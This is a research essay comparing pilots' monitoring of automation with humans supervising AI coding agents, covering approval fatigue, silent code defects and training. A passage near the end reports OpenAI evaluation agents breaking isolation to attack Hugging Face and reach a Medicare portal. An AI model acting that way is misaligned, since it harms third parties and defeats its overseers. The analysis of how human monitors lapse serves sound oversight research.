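Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is about −1.64. The first number, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the average safe prompt and the average dangerous one, as the supervisor sees them. The second, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages, and a higher value means the supervisor is more reluctant to refuse.

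Take an invented supervisor who catches 50% of dangerous prompts at the start of a session and 30% later on:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the session | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Later, if false alarms also fall | 30% | 1.5% | 1.65 | 1.35 |
| Later, if false alarms stay the same | 30% | 5% | 1.12 | 1.08 |

If false alarms drop to 1.5%, the supervisor can tell dangerous prompts from safe ones as well as before, and only the threshold has risen. If false alarms stay at 5%, the supervisor has become worse at telling them apart. (The value of c goes up in that case too, but only because the midpoint has moved. The supervisor still refuses the same share of safe prompts.)

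Someone whose threshold for refusing a command has risen needs a reason to lower it. An employer could make refusing less inconvenient, remind people what a bad command can do, or cut pointless prompts so that each remaining one is more likely to matter. Lowering the threshold also causes some extra false alarms.

None of this helps much when d′ has fallen. With a d′ of 1.12, the supervisor would have to refuse about 13% of safe prompts to get back to 50% hits, or 26 in every 200 instead of the previous ten. A supervisor in that state needs a rest, fewer competing tasks or a clearer description of what the command will do.

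A simpler possibility is that the supervisor reads six prompts in ten as carefully as ever and approves the other four unread. Hits then fall from 50% to 30% and false alarms from 5% to 3%. At those rates, d′ drops to about 1.36 and c rises to 1.20, as if judgement and threshold had both changed, although neither has changed for the prompts the supervisor reads. Distinguishing this from the other two possibilities requires a record of what the supervisor looked at, such as eye tracking or the time spent on each prompt.

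According to an unsigned reference page, *Vigilance and Sustained Attention*, Parasuraman showed in 1979 that the vigilance decrement involves a real loss of sensitivity only when a task loads memory and events come quickly. Permission prompts load memory because the supervisor has to compare each command with a goal they set some time ago. But a prompt usually waits for an answer, so the supervisor partly controls the pace.

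### One dangerous command in a session

The closest equivalent to a cockpit monitoring experiment for AI agents is a test Anthropic published in August 2026, when it made software the default reviewer of commands in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the test, so none of their own files were at risk. They knew they were being evaluated but weren't told which behaviour was of interest.

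Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the text on the screen had changed.

The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%), and the company's machine monitor blocked it 937 times (89%). Testers approved 800 of the commands the monitor blocked and refused six that it let through. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat.

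This decline, often called approval fatigue, fits what Mitchell and colleagues say about permission prompts, but it accounts for very little of the failure. If every tester had done as well as those who met the dangerous command early, they would have caught about 179 of the commands instead of 143, and still approved more than 870. Whatever made people approve dangerous commands was mostly present from early in the session, and professional testers may well have brought it with them.

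The design also leaves some doubt about the decline itself. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may be people who click quickly anyway. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group, or whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous command at random.

It is also hard to say whether the overall rate is too low or too high for real users. Testers may read less carefully than programmers whose own work is at risk. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and the command was "clearly dangerous", which many harmful commands are not. Anthropic sells the product, so it would be valuable for someone with no stake in the result to repeat the study.

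The published results also lack a false alarm rate, so nobody can calculate d′ or c from them. To illustrate, suppose that testers early in a session refused 3% of safe commands, the same share of permission prompts that real users of Claude Code refuse. With a 17% hit rate, their d′ would be about 0.93. If they were still refusing 3% of safe commands after 50 prompts, d′ would have dropped to about 0.24, and they could hardly tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If d′ instead held steady, they must have been refusing only about 0.5% of safe commands by then.

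This difference is almost impossible to notice in a single session. Over 50 safe prompts, a 3% rate means one or two refusals and a 0.5% rate usually means none. The difference would be clear over a thousand sessions, and the vendor may already have the counts.

### What experienced users do

The testers had to keep answering approval prompts, but ordinary users can turn them off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on records of Claude Code use from before the default changed. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

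More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They stopped it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, the fall in approvals is weak evidence that attention has fallen, because experienced users are watching for problems instead of approving steps. Similarly, the pilot monitoring does not approve each movement of the control surfaces.

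The data also fit several other readings, some of which Anthropic points out. At the time, Claude Code required approval for every action by default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users eventually changing that setting. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The figures cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Beginners and veterans may therefore differ partly because the beginners include casual users and the veterans are all very heavy ones.

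Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a fault. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. The study also counts interruptions per turn, not per action. Veterans interrupt 9% of turns and beginners 5%, but if a veteran's turn contains twice as many actions as a beginner's, veterans interrupt slightly less often per action.

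At the company itself, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People may have intervened less because the agent needed less correcting or because they had stopped looking. The rising success rate makes it less likely that inattention explains the whole drop.

People also seem to be less involved in complex work than in simple work. Among actions that agents took through Anthropic's API, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the software that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps.

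### When checking less makes sense

The psychologist Neville Moray objected to much of the research on complacency because people may not need to check a reliable system as often as an unreliable one. Someone with several things to watch has to divide their time among them, and even a person who does this perfectly will sometimes be looking at something else when a fault occurs. So a missed fault doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

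With invented numbers, the calculation for a permission prompt might go like this. Reading a command properly takes 30 seconds. If a dangerous command runs, the damage takes ten hours to repair, and a careful reader recognises half of the dangerous ones. Reading a dangerous command therefore saves five hours on average, 600 times as long as the reading takes, so reading every command is worth the time only if more than one in 600 is dangerous.

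A user whose agent is safer than that, on work that is easy to repair, is right to stop reading. If the damage would take a hundred hours to repair, reading is worthwhile even at one dangerous command in 6,000. People who are worse at recognising dangerous commands have less reason to check for them. For someone who recognises only 13.6% of them, like the paid testers, reading is worthwhile only if at least about one command in 160 is dangerous.

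The weak point is that the user has to know how often the agent does something dangerous, and users learn this very slowly from experience. If one command in 600 is dangerous, there is still a 37% chance of seeing none in the next 600. To have 95% confidence that the rate was lower than one in 600, a user would need to see about 1,800 harmless commands in a row and be sure they hadn't missed a dangerous one. An update to the agent could then make that record out of date. Also, the person who skips the reading isn't always the one who does the repairs.

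Bagheri and Jamieson tested the complacency experiments in this way in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They modeled the best way for a person to divide their looks in the same type of flight simulation and applied the model to results others had already published. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation strayed from that strategy and did worse, so they were not monitoring optimally.

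But their monitoring improved over time. If growing trust had been the problem, their monitoring should have got worse. Bagheri and Jamieson therefore doubted that complacency caused the poor results.

Another result from the 1992 experiment counts against a sensible trade-off. If people with the unchanging program had decided to look at the gauges less so that they could do the other work better, they should have done that work better than the other group. They missed more malfunctions, but Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how well they tracked the target or managed the fuel. People with the unchanging program may have saved themselves some effort, which the experiment didn't measure.

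### Fatigue, habit and choice

"Approval fatigue" is a misleading name, because fatigue is only one reason a person might approve a dangerous command. A tired supervisor tries to check commands but can't sustain the effort. Other supervisors approve out of habit, without considering whether to check, or because they have decided that the prompts aren't worth reading.

The cockpit experiments provide weak evidence of fatigue. Casner and Schooler's pilots showed no decline, and in another experiment, people who only had to watch the gauges monitored them very well in 30-minute sessions. Neither experiment resembles an eight-hour shift or a night flight, where tiredness could matter much more.

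The evidence for habit is stronger. For the last 20 minutes of their experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues switched the program off, so people had to catch all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves. Anyone who had simply been judging whether it was worth looking now had a very strong reason to keep looking. People who had worked with the unchanging program caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the other group.

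Some lapses in attention also seem to be chosen. On the approach, pilots mostly let their minds wander when no call was due. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of people who use Claude Code from the command line have written a standing rule that lets certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules are broad enough to let almost anything through. Writing such a rule is a deliberate act. But Casner and Schooler also found that pilots made no apparent effort to keep other work away from their altitude calls. They were busy with something else when 19% of the calls came due, nearly the same as the 22% for the flight as a whole.

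All three explanations fit the drop from 17% to 5% among the paid testers. Repeating the test with three groups could distinguish between them with little extra work. One group could take a ten-minute break before the dangerous command appears, which should help if they are tired but do little for a habit. For a second group, the prompt could change to require typing the folder's name to approve a deletion, which would interrupt a habit. A third group could lose part of their pay for every dangerous command they approve. If the penalty alone brought the detection rate back up, the testers had been able to check all along but had not thought it worth the effort.

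The answer may still be a mixture, because a choice can turn into a habit. A programmer may reasonably decide not to read an agent's commands on a practice project with nothing to lose. A month later, the same programmer may be approving commands without reading them on a live customer database, where they are worth reading, and never have reconsidered that decision.

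## Whether people notice failures that raise no alarm

The paid testers in Anthropic's study could see the dangerous command on the screen. A silent failure gives a supervisor less evidence, and sometimes that evidence appears only if someone looks for it. Pilots and programmers both miss many silent failures. Pilots often look directly at the evidence but don't act on it, while programmers mostly never produce the evidence at all.

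### Pilots who looked at the wrong mode

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) had 20 experienced airline pilots fly an hour-long trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a Boeing 747-400 simulator while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers put false readings on the flight mode annunciator, and on the approach they removed the indication of whether the aircraft was above or below the correct path. Afterwards they tested what each pilot knew about the automation. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) appears to describe the same experiment before any results were available.

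One event concerned the start of the descent. In cruise, the 747's automation can hold an altitude in two modes with similar names. VNAV PTH ("path") starts the descent automatically at the calculated point, while VNAV ALT ("altitude") keeps the aircraft level. The researchers arranged for the aircraft to be in VNAV ALT, and the annunciator correctly showed that mode.

Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* reports that four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode before the descent point. Of the other 16, nine looked directly at the wrong mode and did nothing. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and couldn't explain it. Results were similar for the other planted problems. Very few of the pilots who looked at the faulty information corrected it.

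The nine pilots may not have registered which of the two modes they were looking at, or they may have read the mode correctly without knowing what it would do. Eye tracking can't distinguish these explanations, and looking more often wouldn't help a pilot who doesn't know what the mode does.

The pilots also spent far more time on basic readings, such as speed and altitude, than on the annunciator. They often didn't check that a mode they had selected was actually on, or notice when the automation changed mode by itself. This habit is understandable, since a wrong mode will eventually show up as a wrong speed or altitude, but it may show up late. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995), an experimenter secretly put the aircraft into the wrong descent mode during an approach. Ten of the 12 pilots didn't notice how fast they were descending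 until they were well off the correct path.

### Asiana Flight 214

On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit the seawall in front of its runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its account in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

The crew was too high on a visual approach. To get down faster, the pilot flying selected an automation mode that changes altitude. But the altitude set on the panel was above the aircraft, so the automation began to climb. The pilot flying disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot puts them and no longer controls airspeed. The pilot flying then lowered the nose. None of the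 three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change of mode.

From then on, the annunciator showed HOLD and the speed display showed the aircraft slowing down. At 500 feet above the airport, the speed had just fallen to 137 knots, the correct speed for the approach, and the lights beside the runway showed the aircraft slightly above the correct path. But the engines were still at idle, the speed was still dropping, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute when it needed about 700. A pilot who glanced at only the speed and the lights would have found the approach in fairly good shape.

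At about 200 feet, the crew realised they were low and slow. They tried to break off the landing below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away. A low-speed caution sounded only in the last seconds.

The NTSB found that the probable cause included the mismanaged descent, the unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, the crew's inadequate monitoring of airspeed, and the late decision to abandon the landing. It listed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems, which Boeing's documentation described inadequately, as a contributing factor. The crew missed both the autothrottle's HOLD mode and the airspeed. The airspeed reading was easy to understand, but a pilot who believes the autothrottle is controlling the speed has less reason to check it. Mumaw and Billman use the same mode to illustrate their point about understanding, asking whether a pilot who sees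 HOLD knows that the autothrottle will not control airspeed.

### Faults that no display shows

Bainbridge's argument suggests that the Asiana crew would have noticed the loss of speed sooner if they had been controlling the thrust themselves all along. *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (Van Den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this idea with faults that developed gradually and triggered no warning.

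Twenty licensed pilots flew a simulated Piper Seneca, a small twin-engine aircraft. Each pilot faced the same two faults twice, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot, with other scenarios in between to make the faults harder to recognise. One fault made the left engine lose all its power over a minute. The other was a build-up of ice that made the aircraft pitch slowly upwards until it stalled, meaning the wings lost lift.

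Pilots took about 20 seconds to notice the engine failure whether they were flying by hand or on autopilot, but they noticed it from different cues. On autopilot, 13 of the 20 saw the drop in manifold pressure, an engine reading on one of the displays. When flying by hand, 13 felt the aircraft rolling and turning. Van Den Eijkel and colleagues suggest that the autopilot freed the pilots to look at the engine instruments.

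The displays gave no obvious indication of the ice. Pilots noticed it after about 70 seconds when flying by hand and 78 seconds on autopilot, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .058). A more telling difference is that eight pilots on autopilot noticed the ice only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two flying by hand.

The two pilots who missed it while flying by hand had probably been correcting for the ice without thinking, pushing the nose down a little at a time. Flying by hand gave them evidence of the problem, but they responded to it without realising what it meant. A programmer who fixes an agent's small mistakes one by one could similarly fail to notice that they all come from one wrong assumption.

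With the autopilot on, the only early sign was that the control column moved forward as the autopilot compensated for the ice. Two of the 13 pilots with their hands on the column noticed the problem only at the stall, compared with six of the seven whose hands were off it. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so those who held the column may have been the more careful ones. Even so, monitoring by resting a hand on the column takes very little effort, and some of the pilots said their airlines recommend keeping the hands near the controls at low altitude.

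Pilots who noticed that something was wrong didn't necessarily know what it was. Only six named ice as a plausible cause, and others suspected a jammed control surface or shifted cargo. The instruction to call out anything unusual probably improved the pilots' results, but the unfamiliar cockpit would have worsened them.

### Code that passes its checks

A programmer reviewing an agent's code usually has more time than a pilot on approach, so silent defects in code are a fair test of whether people miss failures because they lack time. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of this so far. Thirty-six people aged 19 to 35 each did six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. Six called themselves beginners, 23 intermediate and seven advanced.

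In each task, the participant had to have the agent write a single function, such as one that adds up a gym member's charges, and then get it through a set of automatic checks. In two of the six tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had a defect that made the checks fail, with a comment explaining what was wrong. In the other two it had a defect but passed the checks. The participants didn't know which kind of code they would get, though the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, change it, run it on their own examples or question the agent, and they decided when they were finished.

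Two of the 216 task records had no usable outcome, which left 71 silent defects. Participants fixed 28 of them, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Take the task on charges. The program had to add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancellations, but the agent's version ignored refunds as well. Suppose a member paid $50 and got it all back. The total should be zero, and the defective program gives $50. Running the example supplied with the task would not necessarily reveal this. Nor would a test with a cancelled charge, which the program handled correctly. The participant had to think of refunds in particular, try one, and see that the answer was wrong. (Reading the code closely would also work.)

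Dissanayake and colleagues used recordings and logs to reconstruct what people did in all 71 cases. In 65, the participant did something beyond running the required checks. In 40, they tested or examined something specific that the task required, and in 35 this produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 cases and fixed the code in 26. Participants fixed two more defects outside this sequence. The paper's text attributes both fixes to reading and editing the code, but a caption attributes one of them to a generic check.

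Following the text's version, the 43 misses divide up like this:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but not for anything in particular | 23 |
| Checked a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect and did not manage to fix it | 4 |

Most of the loss came from the 23 cases of generic checking, in which the participant typically ran the supplied example again or asked the agent to "check" its own code without saying what to look for. Once a participant had picked a specific requirement to test, roughly seven in eight cases went on from each step to the next. This suggests that supervisors of coding agents need help deciding what to test more than they need reminders to test, since participants already did some kind of extra checking in 92%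 of cases.

The comparison with the 747 pilots is loose, but it shows that the two jobs differ in the evidence available. The pilots' display showed the wrong mode the whole time, and at least nine of the 16 who missed it had looked at the display. In 34 of the 43 missed defects, the programmer never had test evidence that revealed the defect. Programmers have no equivalent of the annunciator to show that the agent has misunderstood refunds, because building one would require knowing in advance that refunds were the problem.

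People fixed more silent defects in the second round of three tasks (18 of 35) than in the first (10 of 36). Between rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had turned out, a form of feedback that airlines also use in training. The share of cases with some extra checking hardly changed, at 92% and 91%, but the share in which people recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. The improvement may come partly from ordinary practice, which Dissanayake and colleagues could not rule out because they had no group that went without feedback.

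### Confidence, activity and gaze

An employer who wants to know whether supervisors are doing their job would like an easier test than planting defects, but the study gives little reason to think one would work.

Participants' confidence was almost no help in telling which silent defects they had fixed and which they had missed. In the first round, it averaged 4.30 for fixed defects and 4.12 for missed ones. In the second round, after many participants had learned that a solution they trusted was wrong, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat better, averaging 4.14 for fixed defects and 3.49 for missed ones. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. These ratings are useful only for comparing a person's checks with their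 other checks, because someone who always gives high ratings isn't necessarily more careful than someone who gives low ones.

Typing speed, deletions and cursor movement also didn't distinguish the defects people fixed from those they missed. People who fixed a defect spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They may have been reading the requirements or thinking about unusual cases. But someone who isn't typing could equally be looking at their phone, so a manager can't infer much from the pauses without knowing what the person was doing.

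They also spent longer on the task, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. This doesn't show that slowing down helps, because someone who finds a defect then has to fix it and test again, which must account for some of the difference. The task with the fewest fixes also took participants longer on average than the task with the most.

Smart glasses recorded where participants looked. Across all participants, their eyes settled on fewer points per minute in tasks where they fixed the defect (147) than in tasks where they didn't (167). But among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other, their eyes settled on slightly more points per minute when they succeeded. The overall difference therefore seems to reflect differences between people more than how well they were looking. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch showed no reliable difference.

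Mumaw and Billman's work on pilots gives reasons to expect that where people look won't reliably show what they notice. A pilot can look at a display while thinking about a holiday or listening to a controller, and can notice a change at the edge of vision. Expectation also affects what people see. Before Spanair Flight 5022 crashed, the crew visually checked the flaps, the wing surfaces that add lift for takeoff, but didn't notice that the setting was wrong. Mumaw and Billman therefore treat a pilot's actions as the best evidence of awareness. For a programmer checking an AI agent's work on a refund feature, the comparable evidence is whether they tried a refund.

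Programmers who were more skilled in Python fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Those with more experience of AI agents did not do better. The rates by skill level are rough, because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Still, the results better fit Bainbridge's view that a monitor needs the skills of the job the machine has taken over. They don't support the hope that people will learn to supervise agents just by using them.

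### After a visible failure

In interviews with 12 other people before the main study, some said an obvious mistake had made them careful again. One had asked an AI system for sources, and it cited an article that didn't exist. That person said this "snapped me out of it". Dissanayake and colleagues looked for the same effect in the programming tasks.

People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues interpret this as scrutiny returning briefly after a failure, then fading after a single success. If so, an agent's obvious mistakes may do little to keep people alert to the hidden ones.

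But the second group had only six people, most of whom contributed two cases each, so the paper presents the finding as suggestive. The size of the drop is also odd. People fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in their round. If the visible failure made people more careful and the effect then wore off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%. Either a correct result made these six people less careful than usual, or they happened to do badly.

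The figures are also slightly inconsistent. Dissanayake and colleagues say people fixed 40% of the silent defects that came after a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35, but the counts for the two groups add up to 13. If the missing case belongs to the smaller group, that group's result doubles to 2 of 11. With the groups combined, people did about as well after a visible failure as before one, and only the division into two groups suggests any effect.

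The overall figure of 39% shouldn't be applied far beyond this study, because it depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. A different set of six tasks could easily have produced a rate of 20% or 60%. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund defect. Only one of the 12 fixed a program that was meant to merge overlapping classes in the same room but also merged back-to-back classes, such as one that ended at ten and another that began at ten. The code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than". Yet people were about equally confident in both programs, at 4.50 for the refunds and 4.08 for the classes.

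The tasks were also short, and the researchers planted the defects. In a large program, the programmer would have many more requirements to keep in mind, and an unnoticed defect could affect code written by someone else. But professionals usually know their own program better than these participants knew an exercise they had just been given, and professionals have more to lose. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and they would check serious work more carefully.

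### The shortcuts that experienced developers take

Professional developers don't claim to check everything an agent does. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, most of whom had at least seven years of programming experience. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They gave it small tasks, let it finish and then reviewed the result, usually using one or more shortcuts.

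Many people relied on the agent's plan, one of the habits Mitchell and colleagues describe. They worked hard on the plan beforehand and then felt they didn't need to check the steps in between. One said of the agent's work, "I don't care what it does in between." A careful plan can prevent misunderstandings, but a plan that says "merge overlapping classes" reads the same whether or not the agent compares the classes correctly.

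Developers also relied on passing tests. One thought that nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for writing good tests, though he recognised that the tests would have to capture everything the product's designers wanted. In the programming study, the tests missed all 71 silent defects. If a developer has the agent write the tests too, the tests may reflect the same misunderstanding as the code.

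As another shortcut, developers skimmed function names, the agent's summary of its changes or a diagram they had asked it to draw. Skimming can reveal a missing component or a function that doesn't belong, but it is much less likely to reveal one wrong symbol in a comparison.

Finally, developers tended to trust the agent when they lacked the expertise to check its work. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and said they "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

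Dhanorkar and colleagues attribute these habits to workload rather than laziness. The developers had more code to read than they had time for, and each time an agent fixed something they had to review the code again, since the fix might have changed other parts too. Code written by somebody else also takes longer to understand. One developer found that even changing a font size took a long time because he hadn't written the program. The shortcuts let people get through the work and catch many visible failures.

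Developers also adjusted their checking to the stakes. One who worked on a large shared system read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration that nobody would use afterwards. Moray's argument about sensible checking allows for this sort of choice. The developer on the shared system was presumably much better placed to find a silent defect, though an interview can't confirm that he found any.

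The interviews recorded what developers said they do and didn't measure how many faults they missed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Passi also co-wrote the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so that paper's similar points about plans and tests aren't separate confirmation. In the programming study, which is more independent, people relied on tests and quick checks when there were faults to miss.

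### Two late discoveries at OpenAI

In both of these studies, someone eventually looked at each piece of work, which may not happen with large numbers of agents. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its own agents were the likely attackers, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

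METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated afterwards and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Looking at each one for ten seconds would take a person more than 190 hours, so nobody could have followed the exchange as it happened. The agents were supposed to be isolated, a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone reading what they write.

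The other discovery took longer. In August, OpenAI learned of access to an Australian Medicare portal that had taken place in June. (Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system.)

The dates alone aren't enough to tell whether someone at OpenAI was watching and missed the signs, or whether no one was watching. Clearer displays or better alarms might have helped someone who was watching, but if no one was, OpenAI would first have had to assign someone to watch.

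## Whether role changes, training and a second checker improve monitoring

To improve monitoring, the airline industry has given the pilot who watches a new title, written duties and training in how to carry them out. Supervisors of AI agents could easily adopt much of this. But the FAA's guidance contains little evidence that these changes helped pilots catch more faults, and two well-known experiments found no clear benefit from adding a second person.

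### From "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring"

Several airlines adopted the new title before it appeared in the FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2003), because they wanted one that described what the pilot does. Their manuals spelled out the second pilot's other work, such as paperwork, passenger announcements and operating the landing gear and flaps, but seldom listed what that pilot should monitor.

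Much of the FAA's advice is about timing. The FAA cites a NASA study of incident reports in which three-quarters of monitoring errors happened while the aircraft was climbing, descending or on approach, and 30% happened while a crew member was programming the flight management system. It therefore advises pilots to leave non-essential tasks for level flight and to discuss the approach before descending. During the last 1,000 feet of a climb or descent, it advises both pilots to concentrate on whether the aircraft levels off at the right altitude.

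The FAA also advised airlines to remove tasks that interfere with monitoring. One airline had required a passenger announcement at 10,000 feet, when controllers were likely to assign a new radio frequency or altitude. It dropped the announcement. Another had required a radio call to the company after landing, and some aircraft strayed onto runways because the first officer was making the call instead of tracking the captain's route. That airline told crews to make the call only when necessary and after crossing all active runways.

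A joint working group of the FAA and the industry wrote the Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014). It makes 20 recommendations, according to NBAA (2014), a business aviation association. The guide recommends that pilots plan their workload around "areas of vulnerability", the parts of a flight where the aircraft is most likely to leave its intended path. It also criticises traditional training for emphasising control of the aircraft over monitoring. It lists the lack of feedback when pilots' monitoring lapses as one barrier to good monitoring (AINonline, *FSF Releases Flight Path Monitoring Guide*, 2014).

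An agent's work has areas of vulnerability too. A supervisor might reasonably ignore the log while an agent reads files, then watch closely when it starts changing a shared database or sending messages to customers. The employer would have to keep other tasks away from the supervisor at those moments, as the airlines did with the announcement and the radio call.

The FAA's later guidance, *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), goes further into training. It recommends that pilots learn to recognise signs that a colleague has stopped monitoring, such as going quiet, fixating on one thing or missing a required callout, and that they practise speaking up with different degrees of assertiveness. It also recommends that instructors ask pilots what the automation will do next and why. This tests the understanding that many of the 747 pilots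 seemed to lack when they looked at the wrong descent mode. A pilot who monitors well also considers that a display may be wrong and looks for other evidence.

### Little measurement of the results

In 2003 the FAA wrote that monitoring "can be significantly improved" by better procedures, by training, and by pilots following both. It repeated the claim almost word for word in its 2017 circular. The FAA does not support the claim in either circular's monitoring guidance by comparing how many faults crews caught with and without these changes.

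The FAA relies mainly on accidents and incident reports, which show that poor monitoring is common when flights go wrong. In one NTSB study, inadequate monitoring or a failure to speak up played a role in 84% of major airline accidents attributed to crew error over 12 years. This evidence is a good reason to want better monitoring, but it can't show that a particular course or job title improves monitoring. It also leaves out the flights on which crews monitored just as badly and landed safely.

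According to Shively and colleagues, early courses in crew resource management, which teaches pilots to work as a team, borrowed from business schools and covered personality and leadership style. The courses aimed to change pilots' attitudes, but trainers found these changes hard to measure and hard to carry over into the cockpit. Over about two decades, training shifted its emphasis to behaviour that an instructor can observe in a simulator.

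A direct test of monitoring training would give trained and untrained crews the same faults and count how many each group caught. The UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, has published much of the material needed for such a test. Its guidance lists subtle failures to use in simulators and suggests assessing pilots partly by measurable events that good monitoring should catch. An employer could test a course for supervisors of AI agents the same way, by planting defects in an agent's code.

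### Sixty flights from the jumpseat

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) gives the most detailed count of what monitoring pilots catch on real flights. Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines between 2005 and 2008. He recorded every deviation from the airline's procedures that he could see, however small, and whether anyone corrected it.

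He recorded 899 deviations, with an average of 15 per flight and a range of one to 38. But each flight contains many opportunities to deviate. One airline's checklists alone had 197 challenges and responses. Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews deviated on well under 1% of opportunities.

Crews or others, such as air traffic controllers, corrected only 18% of the deviations. The other pilot was responsible for 63% of the corrections, so the second person in the cockpit caught about one deviation in nine. Some types were much more likely to be corrected than others:

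| Deviation | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry on the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 |
| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 25 |
| Aircraft system set up wrongly | 62 | 32 |
| Callout late or missing | 211 | 12 |
| Required verification missing | 113 | 1 |

Dismukes and Berman think the difference may reflect how noticeable the consequences are. A wrong panel entry soon makes the aircraft do something odd, whereas a missed check usually has no visible effect. If so, the second pilot is much better at noticing a colleague's flying mistakes than a colleague's failure to check, and a team can stop checking without anyone realising.

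The 18% figure is a poor estimate of how many dangerous errors crews catch. Many of the deviations were trivial, and pilots may have noticed some and sensibly let them pass. In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of deviations had no discernible consequence. Crews corrected 35% of mistakes in operating the aircraft, as opposed to those in checklists or monitoring. Other researchers found correction rates of 36% on airline flights and 63% in a simulator. Only one observer could sit in on each flight, so nobody could check his judgement, and he often had to infer what pilots were looking at from the direction of their heads.

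The study began after the FAA had recommended the new title, and Dismukes and Berman conclude that the industry's efforts to improve monitoring "appear to be falling short". But they had no comparable flights from before the change, and crews might have caught even less under the old title.

### Why pilots skipped checks or did them by rote

On 43 occasions, pilots replied to a checklist item without looking at it, before looking at it, or incorrectly. In 17 cases, the monitoring pilot recited the checklist from memory instead of reading it. Even fairly careful pilots can do these things. A pilot who set a switch a minute ago remembers doing so, but can confuse that memory with one from an earlier flight. Even a pilot who looks may see the switch where they expect it, because it has been in the right place hundreds of times before.

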